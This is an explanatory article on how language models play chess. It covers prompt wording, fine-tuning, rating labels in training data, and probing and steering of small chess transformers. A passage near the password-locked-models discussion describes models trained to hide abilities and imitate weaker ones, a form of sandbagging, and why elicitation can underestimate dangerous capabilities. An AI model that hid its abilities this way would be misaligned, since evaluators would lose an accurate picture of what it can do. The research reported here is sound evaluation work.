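A blogger got a higher rating with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, playing it on Chess.com under the account name "loss-function". The blogger told the model in the prompt that it was a chess grandmaster, should win in as few moves as possible, and did not need to explain its moves. Every prompt also included the complete list of moves. After 19 games with 30 minutes on the clock, the account was rated 1402, with 11 wins, 6 losses and 2 draws.

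The blogger treated an illegal move as a resignation, which is stricter than many later tests, but was more lenient in other ways. Once, the model replied with ten moves that ended in its own checkmate, and the blogger asked again in a new chat. The blogger also decided that one game was a draw. The opponent had been away for half of it, and ChatGPT was winning easily.

A rating estimate based on 12 points from 19 games has a 95 percent range of roughly 160 points either side, before allowing for how Chess.com adjusts the ratings of new accounts. The gap between 1402 and the earlier estimate of 1000 is not reliable evidence of the grandmaster instruction's effect, because the two figures use different scales and one comes from a handful of games against an engine with uncertain ratings.

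Both tests combined the claim of expertise with the full game record, so neither can show what the claim adds. Separating their effects would take four prompts: the full record with and without the grandmaster instruction, and single moves with and without it. The blogger says other prompts led to illegal moves but gives no results for them. The blogger also saw many illegal moves in two games with GPT-4, whereas the earlier post reported that GPT-4 was more reliable than GPT-3.5.

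### Changing one line of the prompt at a time

Chapman (2024), in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, tested prompts much more systematically. The study gave gpt-3.5-turbo the moves up to random points in about 6,800 games and asked for the next move at temperature 1, rather than having it play full matches. About 6,000 of the games were slow games between people on Lichess. The rest were between Stockfish players of different levels or were played by OpenAI's models.

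In the basic prompt, a system message told the model that it was a chess tutor suggesting moves to a student and that its moves should be at a 2,000 Elo level. The user's message contained the whole game in a single block, with no header. Chapman then changed the wording and compared how often the model made an illegal move.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the request for 2,000 Elo | Very little change |
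| State that the model is playing White, which was false half the time | Very little change |
| State that the model is playing Black | Large change, with more accurate play as Black |
| Repeat the task after the list of moves | Much better |
| Add examples of correctly formatted moves | Much worse |

The experiment in the first row comes closest to testing a rating header on a chat model. Its result suggests that stating a high rating does little, but Chapman never tried a low one. The prompt without a rating still described a chess tutor, which implies some competence, so the two prompts may have signaled much the same playing strength to the model.

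Illegal moves are also a poor measure of skill inference, which predicts that a low rating will produce weaker moves, not illegal ones. Chapman did measure move quality through "regret", or how much worse Stockfish 16 judged the model's move to be than its own choice. But regret varied widely from move to move. To compare prompts fairly, Chapman also had to exclude every position where any prompt produced an illegal move, and these were often the positions most likely to show a difference in quality.

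The examples may have hurt performance because of flaws in the prompt. It gave "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#" as models of correct output, but the last is not standard notation. A capture on d3 by a rook from the a-file is written "Raxd3". The prompt also showed these moves without the games that led to them, so they illustrated the output format but not the task of continuing a game record.

Chapman found that the model was much better at choosing moves in games between people rated at least 1,800 on Lichess than in games between people rated below 1,400. A model that inferred skill from earlier moves would show this pattern. But weaker players also reach stranger positions, and a model may handle those worse even if it doesn't estimate the players' strength. Carlini's puzzles with absurd histories have a similar problem, although their final positions stayed the same.

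Splitting the game into alternating user and assistant messages, with one move in each, made illegal moves more common and the legal moves weaker. Among the prompts that almost always produced valid notation, the illegal move rate ranged from about 5 percent to a little over 25 percent. If every move carried the same independent risk, a model with a 5 percent rate would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only about 13 percent of the time, and a model with a 25 percent rate would almost never do so.

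gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move about 0.1 percent of the time as White and 0.25 percent as Black, which would let it complete at least nine in ten games of that length. However, Chapman prompted it with a 17-tag grandmaster header like Acher's original one, and set the result tag so that the model's side had won. The chat model received no header, so the comparison combines the effects of the header, the interface and the model's training.

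In the positions where every prompt produced a legal move, the chat model with its best prompts and no rating header chose moves of similar quality to those of the completion model with a header. Chapman couldn't confidently distinguish their move quality, though leaving out the difficult positions may have hidden a gap. Much of the visible difference between the models was in how reliably they produced legal moves.

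### Examples and repeated moves with GPT-4o

In November 2024, a week after publishing the comparison of 13 models, Dynomight published a second post about getting better chess from GPT-4o. Willison reports that extensive work on the prompt made GPT-4o almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. He says the two changes with the biggest effect were giving the model three examples of an input and the expected output, and encouraging it to write out all the earlier moves before adding its own.

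Three short examples contain too little chess to teach a model the game. If they improved GPT-4o's moves, the model must already have had most of the skill, and the examples helped by making the task clearer. Each example paired an answer with the game it responded to, unlike Chapman's list of sample moves. That difference could explain why examples helped one chat model and hurt the other, though the models also differed.

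The model can also repeat the full record from the user's message in its own reply and then continue it, so the text just before the new move looks much like a PGN file. In effect, the chat model does the job of a completion model. Willison describes the repetition as a way to help the model reconstruct the position, which is also plausible, since it gives the model more text to work through before it chooses a move. However, a mistake in copying one move changes the position for every move after it.

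Neither change involves the players' names or ratings, so the improvement is evidence that format matters for a chat model. It does not show whether a rating header would have improved play further.

One reader objected that Dynomight had again given no figures for illegal moves. If the program still played a random move after ten failed attempts, a prompt could improve the results either by making the model choose better moves or by reducing the number of random ones. If the opponent was still Stockfish at its lowest setting, the games also couldn't show exactly how close GPT-4o came to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

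### Help with legal moves

Giving a model the legal moves, or checking its answers, deals with illegal moves more directly than any change to the prompt's wording, but it doesn't make the model good at choosing among the legal ones. *LLM Chess* tested more than 50 models that could request the list of legal moves at any time. Only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

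A separate experiment tested RedPajama, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on puzzles with a forced checkmate. Adding an external checker raised the share of legal moves from 19.3 to 95.3 percent, but the share of best moves rose only from 1.2 to 21.2 percent.

In *Teaching LLMs chess, the hard way* (2025), a programmer used reinforcement learning to reward a 3-billion-parameter model for its play. The model learned to make legal moves once the prompt listed them, but its explanations were nonsense about king safety. The programmer thought the starting model knew too little chess for this training to work well.

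### Games against GPT-4.5

Two LessWrong users compared prompts for GPT-4.5, a chat model that OpenAI released in early 2025. The first sent each move with the FEN and PGN of the game so far and asked for only a move in reply. The second told the model that it was Magnus Carlsen, asked for its next move in standard notation, and then sent moves one at a time. The second user said the model played roughly like a good club player with this prompt, but gave no rating or number of games and didn't mention trying another player's name for comparison.

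Sending moves one at a time worked worst for GPT-3.5. If the second user's impression is right, GPT-4.5 depended less on seeing the game in one block. GPT-4 had already been somewhat less dependent on this in the 2023 games.

Another commenter proposed a test much closer to a rating header. Game records are short, so the user could fill the prompt with many finished games between grandmasters before the new one. If the model imitates the level of play in its context, its moves should improve.

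The first user doubted that this would work on a chat model. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the user expected such a model to try to win regardless of whose games came before. The commenter replied that this training rewards a model for getting the raters' approval, not for winning. A rater might mainly punish illegal moves, or prefer a move that is good but not too good. The commenter also thought that the training probably contained very little chess, so the model's habits from pretraining might survive almost unchanged.

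Which side is right determines whether a header could affect a chat model at all. If chat training has taught the model to look for the best move it can find, evidence about the players' strength will not change its moves. If the model still predicts what the players in the record would do, such evidence should matter as much as it does for a completion model. The proposed test could distinguish these possibilities if the user ran it twice, once with grandmaster games and once with beginners' games. Neither side reported trying it.

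### Fine-tuning on two formats

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of a particular task. Chapman fine-tuned separate copies of gpt-3.5-turbo on the different prompts using best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers to each prompt and the copy trains on the best of them.

After this training, the differences caused by wording largely disappeared, but the difference caused by message structure remained. Copies that received the game in one block made few illegal moves, while those that received it as alternating messages made clearly more. None made legal moves as consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had no extra training.

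Chapman also counted how often the copies chose the same move. The five copies trained on the single block agreed with one another the most, which suggests that they had converged on one way of playing. The copies trained on alternating messages agreed with these five less often than the model had with single-block prompts before any fine-tuning, so training on the worse format apparently did not give the model access to the same chess-playing behaviour.

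The two formats differ only in the labels between the moves. Chapman takes this as evidence that a superficial difference can limit a model's performance even after training meant to remove it.

An OpenAI employee described a fine-tuning experiment on X. Dynomight understood the post to mean that training on 100 examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If so, Chapman's failure to reach that level may be due more to the choice of examples or settings than to a lasting effect of chat training. But this is one person's reading of a short post, and it's unclear whether "level" refers to legal moves, strength or both.

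Commenters on Chapman's study raised similar doubts, asking how many examples Chapman used, how many answers the model produced for each prompt, and whether each format was run more than once. One asked whether training on known good moves, instead of the best of the model's own, would give the same result. The same commenter suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small set of added weights, which would make it a weak way to change a model. Chapman first published the study as *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* and adopted the narrower title after a commenter proposed it.

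### A measured score as a lower bound

The argument behind Chapman's study can be put in a line of notation. Let S(m) be the score that a model gets with method m, where m includes the prompt, the format and any fine-tuning. If capability means the best performance that any method can bring out, then

capability = max over all m of S(m) ≥ S(m) for any one method

Each result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. In ordinary conversation, GPT-3.5 couldn't make legal moves beyond about move 14, but when given the full record, it checkmated Stockfish level 1.

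The bound holds only within the margin of error, because a lucky run of games can give a score above the method's true average. If a program gives the model a list of legal moves or several attempts, the score measures the model and the program together.

The argument matters most to people who need an upper bound, such as a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous. In a common procedure that Chapman describes, the evaluator chooses a reasonable prompt, collects good examples in that format, fine-tunes the model and measures the result. The evaluator then assumes that other reasonable formats would have given about the same score, and concludes that probably nobody could get a substantially better result from the same model for substantially less money.

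Chapman's two groups of copies are a counterexample to that assumption, though it has some intuitive support. If a model has already learned to choose chess moves in pretraining, fine-tuning only has to connect a new prompt to that ability. This should be easy compared with teaching the model to play better, so every competent fine-tuning run should quickly reach the same level and then stall. But an evaluator who happened to choose alternating messages would have underestimated the ceiling, and could not have detected the mistake from that run's results alone.

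Critics accepted the result more readily than the general conclusion. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in exactly this notation and very few as alternating messages, which could make chess unusually sensitive to format. One commenter also argued that a determined fine-tuning effort with many settings might still be the most efficient way to find a model's limit, even if a single run often falls short.

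### Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches one

The inequality assumes that the method doesn't change the model's skill. Prompting meets this assumption because it doesn't alter the weights. Fine-tuning does alter them, so a high score afterwards may reflect something the model learned during fine-tuning. In that case, the score is a lower bound on the fine-tuned model's skill, not the original model's.

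Fine-tuning can teach chess. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on positions in FEN with the best move for each, and report a rating of 1788 against Stockfish when the model could draw ten samples. That is about the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it is not evidence that the model could already play at club level before fine-tuning. In a smaller project, a student fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an old 1.5-billion-parameter model, on chess tasks. The fine-tuned model compared favourably at generating moves with ChatGPT, which had only a few examples in its prompt.

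The second attempt in *Teaching LLMs chess, the hard way* shows how the two effects can mix. Before further reinforcement learning, the programmer switched to a larger model and trained it on explanations written by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, keeping only those that ended in a move Stockfish rated as good. Any later improvement could come from the larger model's existing knowledge, the other model's explanations, or the filtering with Stockfish.

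The amount of training gives a rough indication of whether it taught the model to play or recovered skill it already had. If 100 examples raised GPT-3.5 to the level of a good club player, they can't have taught it the game, because people need thousands of games to reach that level and language models generally need more data than people do. Best-of-N training also adds less outside information than training on an engine's moves, since the model generates every answer itself. It still adds some, because whoever picks among the answers has to know which one is best.

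Another approach is to hide a skill on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can then compare the model's performance with the password to how well it performs without it after fine-tuning. A commenter on Chapman's study who had worked on such experiments wrote that fine-tuning recovered far less of the hidden ability when it used the wrong learning rate or too few passes through the data. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing, even when the evaluator chooses a sensible format.

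In the popular claim about rating headers, the header is an unplanned password of this kind. However, an ordinary chess model's full strength is unknown, so its recovered play can't be measured against it. The nearest substitute is a comparison with a control model that had little chess in its pretraining. If the same fine-tuning brought both models to the same level, most of the skill must have come from the fine-tuning. If only the chess model improved, it must already have had ability that its earlier play didn't reflect. Chapman fine-tuned only gpt-3.5-turbo, so this comparison isn't possible from that study.

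## Models trained on games labelled with ratings

OpenAI has not disclosed which games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on, so a weak response to the header could come from the model or from its data. Three research teams have trained chess models on known collections of games labelled with the players' ratings. Two of these models, Allie and UniMaia, choose different moves when the stated rating changes. The third, ChessGPT, was trained on ratings as ordinary text in PGN headers, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been. ChessGPT's moves were about equally good whatever rating the prompt gave.

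### ChessGPT and ratings in PGN headers

In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) further trained an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters on chess books, forum posts, puzzles and about 21 million games. They kept the games' headers, partly because the ratings indicate how strong the players were.

| Source of the games | Number | Typical ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 17.5 million | 1,000–2,000 |
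| Professional players | 440,000 | 2,000–2,800 |
| Chess engines | 3 million | 2,800–3,700 |

The data covers almost every level, but ratings are less closely tied to moves than the table makes it seem. Some records of strong players have empty rating tags, including one printed example, a 1966 game between Bronstein and Suetin. Ratings above 2,800 come almost entirely from engine games, whose headers also name the programs, so the rating adds little information.

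To test whether the model used the ratings, the team took about 2,000 positions from real Lichess games and gave ChessGPT the moves so far. The header had question marks for the names and a rating for each player. Stockfish ranked every legal move, with the best scoring 100 percent, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced between them. A player choosing at random would average about 50. These are the results with White:

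| Stated rating | Average move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1,000 | 59.4 |
| 1,200–1,500 | 58.9 |
| 1,700–2,000 | 59.6 |
| 2,700–3,000 | 59.8 |

Each score has a margin of about one point, so the 0.4-point difference between the lowest and highest ratings could easily be chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned an average way of playing and applied it at every rating, perhaps because their training method put too little emphasis on the header. They also examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. In the prompt they show, the model gave the ratings a little attention. Attention weights are only a rough guide, since they don't measure how far the ratings changed the move.

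The test was unlikely to find an effect. In both printed examples, each player had already made more than 20 moves. If the model infers the players' skill, those moves should largely outweigh the header. Both headers also listed the model's side as the winner and rated its opponent at least 1,000 points lower.

A more serious problem is that the scores for Black seem to run backwards, perhaps because they use White's chances of winning. In the one Black example, a pawn is attacking Black's queen. Moves that save the queen score close to 0, while knight moves that leave it to be captured score close to 100. The Black scores are nearly the same at every stated rating, from 51.9 to 53.0, whichever way the scale runs.

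ChessGPT also predicted human moves poorly. When Siu and Istead later gave it headers with the players' real ratings, it matched 43.8 percent of moves in a sample of Lichess games. On the same positions, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct matched 56.7 percent, and the engine network Lc0 matched 42.6 percent.

ChessGPT did respond strongly to other text placed before the moves. When the prompt described the opening, the model matched 80 percent of the moves in a set of opening positions. Allie, which cannot take an opening's name as input, matched 61.5 percent. An opening's name often comes close to determining the next move, which a rating almost never does.

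### How much a rating helps prediction

A model learns to use a label only if the label helps it predict the text. A rough calculation shows how little a rating can help. Suppose that strong players choose a certain move 70 percent of the time and weak players 40 percent, and that half of all players are strong. Knowing which kind of player is moving lowers the average prediction error, measured in bits, by

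H(0.55) − ½ × [H(0.7) + H(0.4)] = 0.067 bits

H(p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p. If the earlier moves have raised the probability that the player is strong to 95 percent, the saving falls to 0.013 bits.

For comparison, guessing at random among 30 legal moves leaves 4.9 bits of uncertainty. Learning where the pieces are and which moves make sense removes a large part of that, so learning chess can improve a small model's predictions much more than learning to use the rating. ChessGPT was trained on its data only once, and games were only part of that data, so training may have ended well before the rating was worth learning.

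The calculation also indicates that a label helps more when the data contains an even mix of skill levels and when the model has little other evidence of who is playing.

### Allie's rating tokens

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a transformer built to play at its opponent's level. Allie reads moves instead of text. Its vocabulary consists of 1,968 possible moves and special tokens for information about the game. Every training game begins with one token for each player's rating.

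A separate token for each rating from 500 to 3000 would have left few games to learn each one from. It also wouldn't have told the model that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. The team therefore used only two learned tokens, a weak one for 500 and a strong one for 3000, and blended them for a player rated k:

e_k = g × e_weak + (1 − g) × e_strong, where g = (3000 − k)/2500

Each e is a vector, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. For a player rated 1500, g is 1500/2500 = 0.6, so the token is 60 percent weak and 40 percent strong. At 1510, g is 0.596 and the vector is almost the same, so the model also applies what it learns from games at one rating to neighbouring ratings. In PGN text, 1499 and 1500 share only their first digit, although they are nearly equal in strength.

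The formula makes the input change evenly with the rating, but the strength of play doesn't have to change evenly, because the rest of the network can respond to the token in whatever way best predicts the moves.

The team trained Allie on 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. Most players on the site have low or middling ratings, so the team discarded many of their games until each 100-point rating band contributed about equally. Training made around 40 passes through this data.

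### How closely Allie matched the requested rating

The team then let Allie play on Lichess against people rated from 1,000 to 2,600. Its four versions and a comparison system built from Maia networks played 7,483 games in total. For each 200-point band of opponents, the team calculated a performance rating. The error in the table is the difference between that rating and the opponents' average rating.

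| Version of Allie | Average error | Largest error | Rating against players around 1,100 | Rating against players around 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's rating as label, temperature 1, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Label fixed at 2,500, most probable move, no search | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Opponent's rating as label, fixed amount of search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Opponent's rating as label, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

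In the first row, the requested rating rises by about 1,400 points and Allie's performance by about 1,000. This version was roughly an even match for players below 2,100 but scored 11 percent against those above 2,400. No published test of a PGN header has found nearly as large a change in strength.

However, the label always matched the opponent's rating, so the opponent's moves changed along with it, and a weak opponent's moves are also evidence that the game is between weak players. The version with a fixed label of 2500 helps separate the two influences because it played weak opponents without a label that matched their strength. It won nearly every game. Its largest error, 677 points, is the rating difference that FIDE's table gives for a score of 99 percent. With a score that high, the estimated rating of 1799 is imprecise, and the true strength may have been well above it.

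Allie therefore didn't weaken to match its opponents when the label was high. This version also always chose the most probable move, which improves play on its own. Against players around 2,500, where the two versions without search had nearly the same label, it was 124 points stronger than the version that sampled its moves. Against players around 1,100, it was 665 points stronger, so the label probably accounts for most of that gap. Testing Allie with a label of 2,500 at temperature 1 against weak players would better isolate the label's effect, but the team doesn't report such a test.

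The number of games limits the precision of these figures. If the games were spread evenly over the five systems and eight bands of opponents, each system would have about 190 games against each band, and each performance rating would have a standard error of at least 25 points. Part of the 49-point average error in the last row could therefore be chance. The shortfall of about 350 points against the strongest players in the first row is much too large to be chance.

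### What search adds

The last two versions in the table use Monte-Carlo tree search. The program tries possible continuations, estimates who would win from each, and shifts its choice towards moves that lead to better positions. Allie itself makes these estimates, which it learned to do from the results of human games. The fixed version explores 50 continuations per move. The adaptive version also averages 50 but explores more in positions where Allie predicts a person would think longer.

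Adaptive search made Allie about 60 points stronger against the weakest group and about 390 points stronger against the strongest, compared with the version that sampled its moves without search. A high rating label alone did not produce expert play. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a model that predicts their next move in a single step can't always reproduce the result. A player rated 2038 who beat the version without search complained that it had given away a piece for no visible reason.

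Allie fell far short of its label at the top of the scale, even though the label affected its play. A model can therefore be predicting a grandmaster's moves and still play well below grandmaster level. In the 2023 results, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played far below the ratings in its headers, but that alone doesn't show that the headers had no effect.

### Playing better than the training data

The rating in the label isn't a strict upper limit either. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess game records and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible and tested the explanation experimentally.

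The mechanism works like a majority vote. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position and the rest split equally among three mistakes. At temperature 1, a model that predicts these players perfectly also plays the best move 40 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most popular move more often, which in this case is the best one.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each mistake |
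|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A model that plays the most common move in each position can outplay every player whose games it was trained on. The players make different mistakes, so the best move can be the most common choice even when most of them miss it.

Low temperature removes scattered errors, but it doesn't help when a mistake is more common than the right move. If 50 percent of players fall for a trap and only 30 percent find the right move, a model at temperature 0 will play into the trap every time. A high rating label could help here by giving more weight to the moves of stronger players, who are more likely to avoid the trap.

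At temperature 0, a model trained on games by players of mixed ability could play better than most of them without a header, so gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's good play at that temperature isn't evidence that the header worked. The model's much weaker play in Acher's games at temperature 0.8 fits this explanation.

### UniMaia and ratings in ordinary sentences

UniMaia is evidence that a rating doesn't have to come as a special token like Allie's, despite ChessGPT's failure. Siu and Istead built it by combining a version of Lc0 with a language model that reads a description of the game, which can include the players' ratings, the time control or the opening. They generated the descriptions from 2,208 templates, many of which leave out some of this information, and trained the system to predict human moves in Lichess games from 2013 to 2022.

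The original chess network is frozen, so training does not change it. A second, trainable copy takes the prompt as input and adds a correction at each layer of the original and another to the final move probabilities. All the corrections start at zero, so before training the system plays exactly like the original network, which is very strong. It has to learn from human games to play worse when the prompt specifies a weaker player.

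To see what the model had learned, they varied the stated rating for fixed positions from the opening, middlegame and endgame, and plotted the probabilities of the five leading moves. In all three phases, the probabilities followed clear trends as the rating rose, with some local bumps, especially in openings with many reasonable moves. The model had apparently learned strength as a continuous scale, although it received each rating as ordinary digits.

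The pattern broke down when the prompt asked for a rating far below those in UniMaia's training data, which contained none under 600 because Lichess didn't allow lower ratings during those years. The move probabilities then shifted part of the way back towards stronger play. Siu and Istead think this happened because the frozen network is still biased towards strong moves and the training data contained few examples of very weak play to counteract that bias. Asking for a rating outside the training data can therefore bring back a model's default behaviour instead of producing a more extreme version of what the user wanted.

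These results concern move probabilities, and UniMaia played no games that would show how many rating points the shifts are worth. Small changes in wording or formatting can also noticeably alter its moves, particularly in unusual prompts. An experimenter who compares two rating headers in only one format could mistake an effect of the wording or formatting for an effect of the rating.

The language model inside UniMaia is ChessGPT with a small set of added weights. ChessGPT had shown no response to ratings when choosing moves itself, but it could supply them in a usable form to a chess network. In an early test on one year of games, UniMaia matched 52.0 percent of human moves with the added weights and 51.5 percent without them. Those figures reflect everything in the prompt, not just the ratings, but it still seems likely that ChessGPT could already represent ratings and had never learned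 to use them to choose moves.

### When a rating label works

| Model | Form of the rating | Skill in the training games | Other evidence about the players | Effect of the stated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessGPT | PGN tag, sometimes empty | Mostly 1,000–2,000, with some professionals and engines | All earlier moves | None found in move quality |
| Allie | A blended token for each player in every game | Roughly equal numbers in each 100-point band | All earlier moves | Large, but flattening above about 2,100 |
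| UniMaia | Ordinary text, sometimes left out | About 600–3,400, with common ratings reduced | The last eight positions, and sometimes moves in the prompt | Gradual changes in move probabilities |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN tag, if its data included headers | Unknown | All earlier moves | No published test with low ratings |

UniMaia learned from ratings written as text, so a special token isn't necessary. One may still make learning easier, because Allie's formula supplies the order of the ratings, while a language model has to work it out from digits. A wide range of skill in the training games isn't enough. ChessGPT's games ranged from beginners to the strongest engines, but they were unbalanced, with most from the middle of the scale.

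How much a model needs the label may matter more. UniMaia's chess network receives only the current position and the seven before it, which contain much less evidence about the players than a full game record, so the rating in the prompt supplies information that the network can't easily infer. Allie receives the full record, but at the start of a game the rating tokens are its only information about skill. Balancing the training data across skill levels made these tokens more useful, because without them every level was about equally likely.

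The most plausible explanation for the difference is that ChessGPT's training did less to encourage use of the rating. The earlier moves supplied much of the same information, some headers had no ratings, and the model still had a lot of basic chess to learn. But the three models also differ in size, design and amount of training. Settling the question would require training one model several times on the same games, changing only the form of the label or the balance of ratings.

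### What this suggests about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is most like ChessGPT in form, since it reads the whole game as text. Its general training put no special emphasis on the ratings. If OpenAI filtered its training games as it did GPT-4's, they also covered a narrower range of skill than the data of any of the three models. All of this suggests that rating headers have a small effect on it, as does the slight gain that Siu and Istead got from giving it the players' real ratings.

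However, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted human moves far better than ChessGPT did. Once a model has learned to use most of the information in the position, it may go on to learn weaker clues such as the rating, even if the rating reduces its prediction loss by only a hundredth of a bit per move. Too little is known about the size and training data of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to calculate whether it reached that point. ChessGPT shows that a model can be trained on millions of rating headers without learning to play by them, but a much stronger model trained on the same kind of text might have learned to.

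## Finding player skill inside a chess model

A match shows which moves a model chooses, but not whether it first estimated the players' strength. When a model's weights are public, a researcher can look for that estimate inside the model. In 2024, Karvonen used the internal activations of two small models to tell strong players from weak ones, and he made the models play better or worse by changing those activations. The models were never given ratings, so any estimate of skill came from the moves.

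### Models that see only moves

Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. The models received each game as a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and learned to predict the next character. To move a knight to f3, a model outputs N, f and 3 in turn. Karvonen did not give the models the rules of chess or a representation of the board.

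The larger model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against Stockfish's lowest level. He estimates that level's Elo rating at about 1,300, which implies a rating of about 1,400 for the model. He also checked 100 of the model's games against the training data, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a recorded game.

The models' character set rules out rating tags. It has 32 characters, all used in lists of moves: ten digits, eight letters for the files of the board, five letters for the pieces, and nine others for castling, captures, checks, promotions, punctuation and the break between games. It lacks the square brackets, quotation marks and W that a `WhiteElo` tag needs. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, explains that every training batch began with a semicolon followed directly by "1." and the first move, which left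 no place there for a bare number to serve as a rating.

### Decoding skill with a linear probe

For each character of its input, every layer of these models outputs 512 numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂

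The skill probe computes one weighted sum for "weak" and another for "strong", then converts the two into probabilities. A weighted sum can do very little chess analysis, so if the probe is accurate, the model has probably already done most of that analysis.

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Most ratings were between 1,550 and 1,900, so even a guess near the middle was seldom far off. He then switched to the clearer test of separating players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050.

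| Network | Players classified correctly | Board squares classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 90.5% | 99.6% |
| 8 layers, trained | 88.6% | 99.1% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 70.2% | 75.0% |

The last column comes from a separate set of probes, which identified the piece, if any, on each square. The random networks do fairly well because they still preserve some information about their input, such as which characters have appeared, so they are a better baseline than chance. The skill probe's error rate was 31 percent on the random 16-layer model and just under 10 percent on the trained one.

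The test excludes players rated between 1,550 and 2,050, who make up most of the Lichess players in the data. It also starts at turn 25, after the model has processed many moves from both sides, whereas a header should matter most in the opening. Karvonen acknowledges that the probe may detect something that only correlates with skill. For example, strong players choose some openings more often, and a model could track the opening without estimating either player's strength.

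The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer. The board probes peaked earlier, at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and layer 12 in the 16-layer model. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the board state and some candidate moves while it estimates skill, and that the estimate then influences the choice of move in the last layers. However, skill probes on the random networks also improved with depth, which he found odd, so the location of the peak only weakly supports his hypothesis.

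### Changing the skill estimate

A model can contain information that it doesn't use, so Karvonen tested whether the skill information affects play by changing it and having the models play Stockfish.

He ran each model on 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and averaged the activations between turns 25 and 35 for each group. Subtracting the weak average from the strong one gave a skill vector of 512 numbers, v. He then added a multiple of it to the model's activations x:

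x′ = x + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards strong play and a negative α towards weak play. Karvonen made this change in several layers at once and at every character, including those before turn 25. If α is too large, the model outputs illegal moves and random characters, so he used only settings that kept more than 98 percent of moves legal. In the larger model, a second vector, made from the probe's weights, worked almost as well as the first.

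The table gives each model's score over 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, with draws counting as half. The unmodified scores differ a little from those above because he limited the engine's search differently.

| Model and starting position | Unmodified | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
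| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, subtracting the vector in normal games made each model about 490 points weaker. Adding it made the larger model about 23 points stronger and the smaller one about 36. Some of these small gains may be luck, since Karvonen reports the best result from several settings.

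He suggests that the gains were small because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, above the models' own level. The models were already predicting moves by players stronger than they could fully imitate, so aiming for a higher skill level changed little. A grandmaster header may likewise have little effect on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct if OpenAI filtered that model's training games as it did GPT-4's.

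The large drops are weaker evidence than they look, because shifting activations in almost any direction can worsen a model's play. Karvonen reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size. Random damage is much less likely to explain the improvement in games that began with random moves.

### Games that begin with random moves

After 20 random moves, the larger model's score fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent, a loss of roughly 420 rating points. The drop resembles the one Carlini saw when he gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct absurd game histories. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost score in both models.

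The positions themselves might have caused the drop, for instance by being too chaotic for skill to matter. Karvonen, posting on a forum as karvonenadam, tested this by playing different levels of Stockfish against each other. In one pairing, the stronger level scored 81.2 percent both from the normal start and after 20 random moves. In another, the stronger level's score rose from 65.5 to 72.8 percent after the random moves. The stronger level always played White, which may have helped it in odd positions, but these games don't suggest that random openings generally eliminate an advantage in skill.

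Karvonen's explanation is that the model infers low skill from the 20 random moves, which look like weak play. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4 percent of them as low-skill. This fits his explanation, but he had trained the probe on ordinary human games, and it had to classify every game as either low-skill or high-skill, even if the activations resembled neither.

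### Restored effort or better board tracking

The model may instead have represented the board less accurately after the random moves. In that case, the vector might have worked by improving that representation, not by making the model predict stronger players' moves.

One argument against this is that the vector is the same 512 numbers at every move of every game, so it can't contain information about a particular position, such as whether a knight is on c6 or d7.

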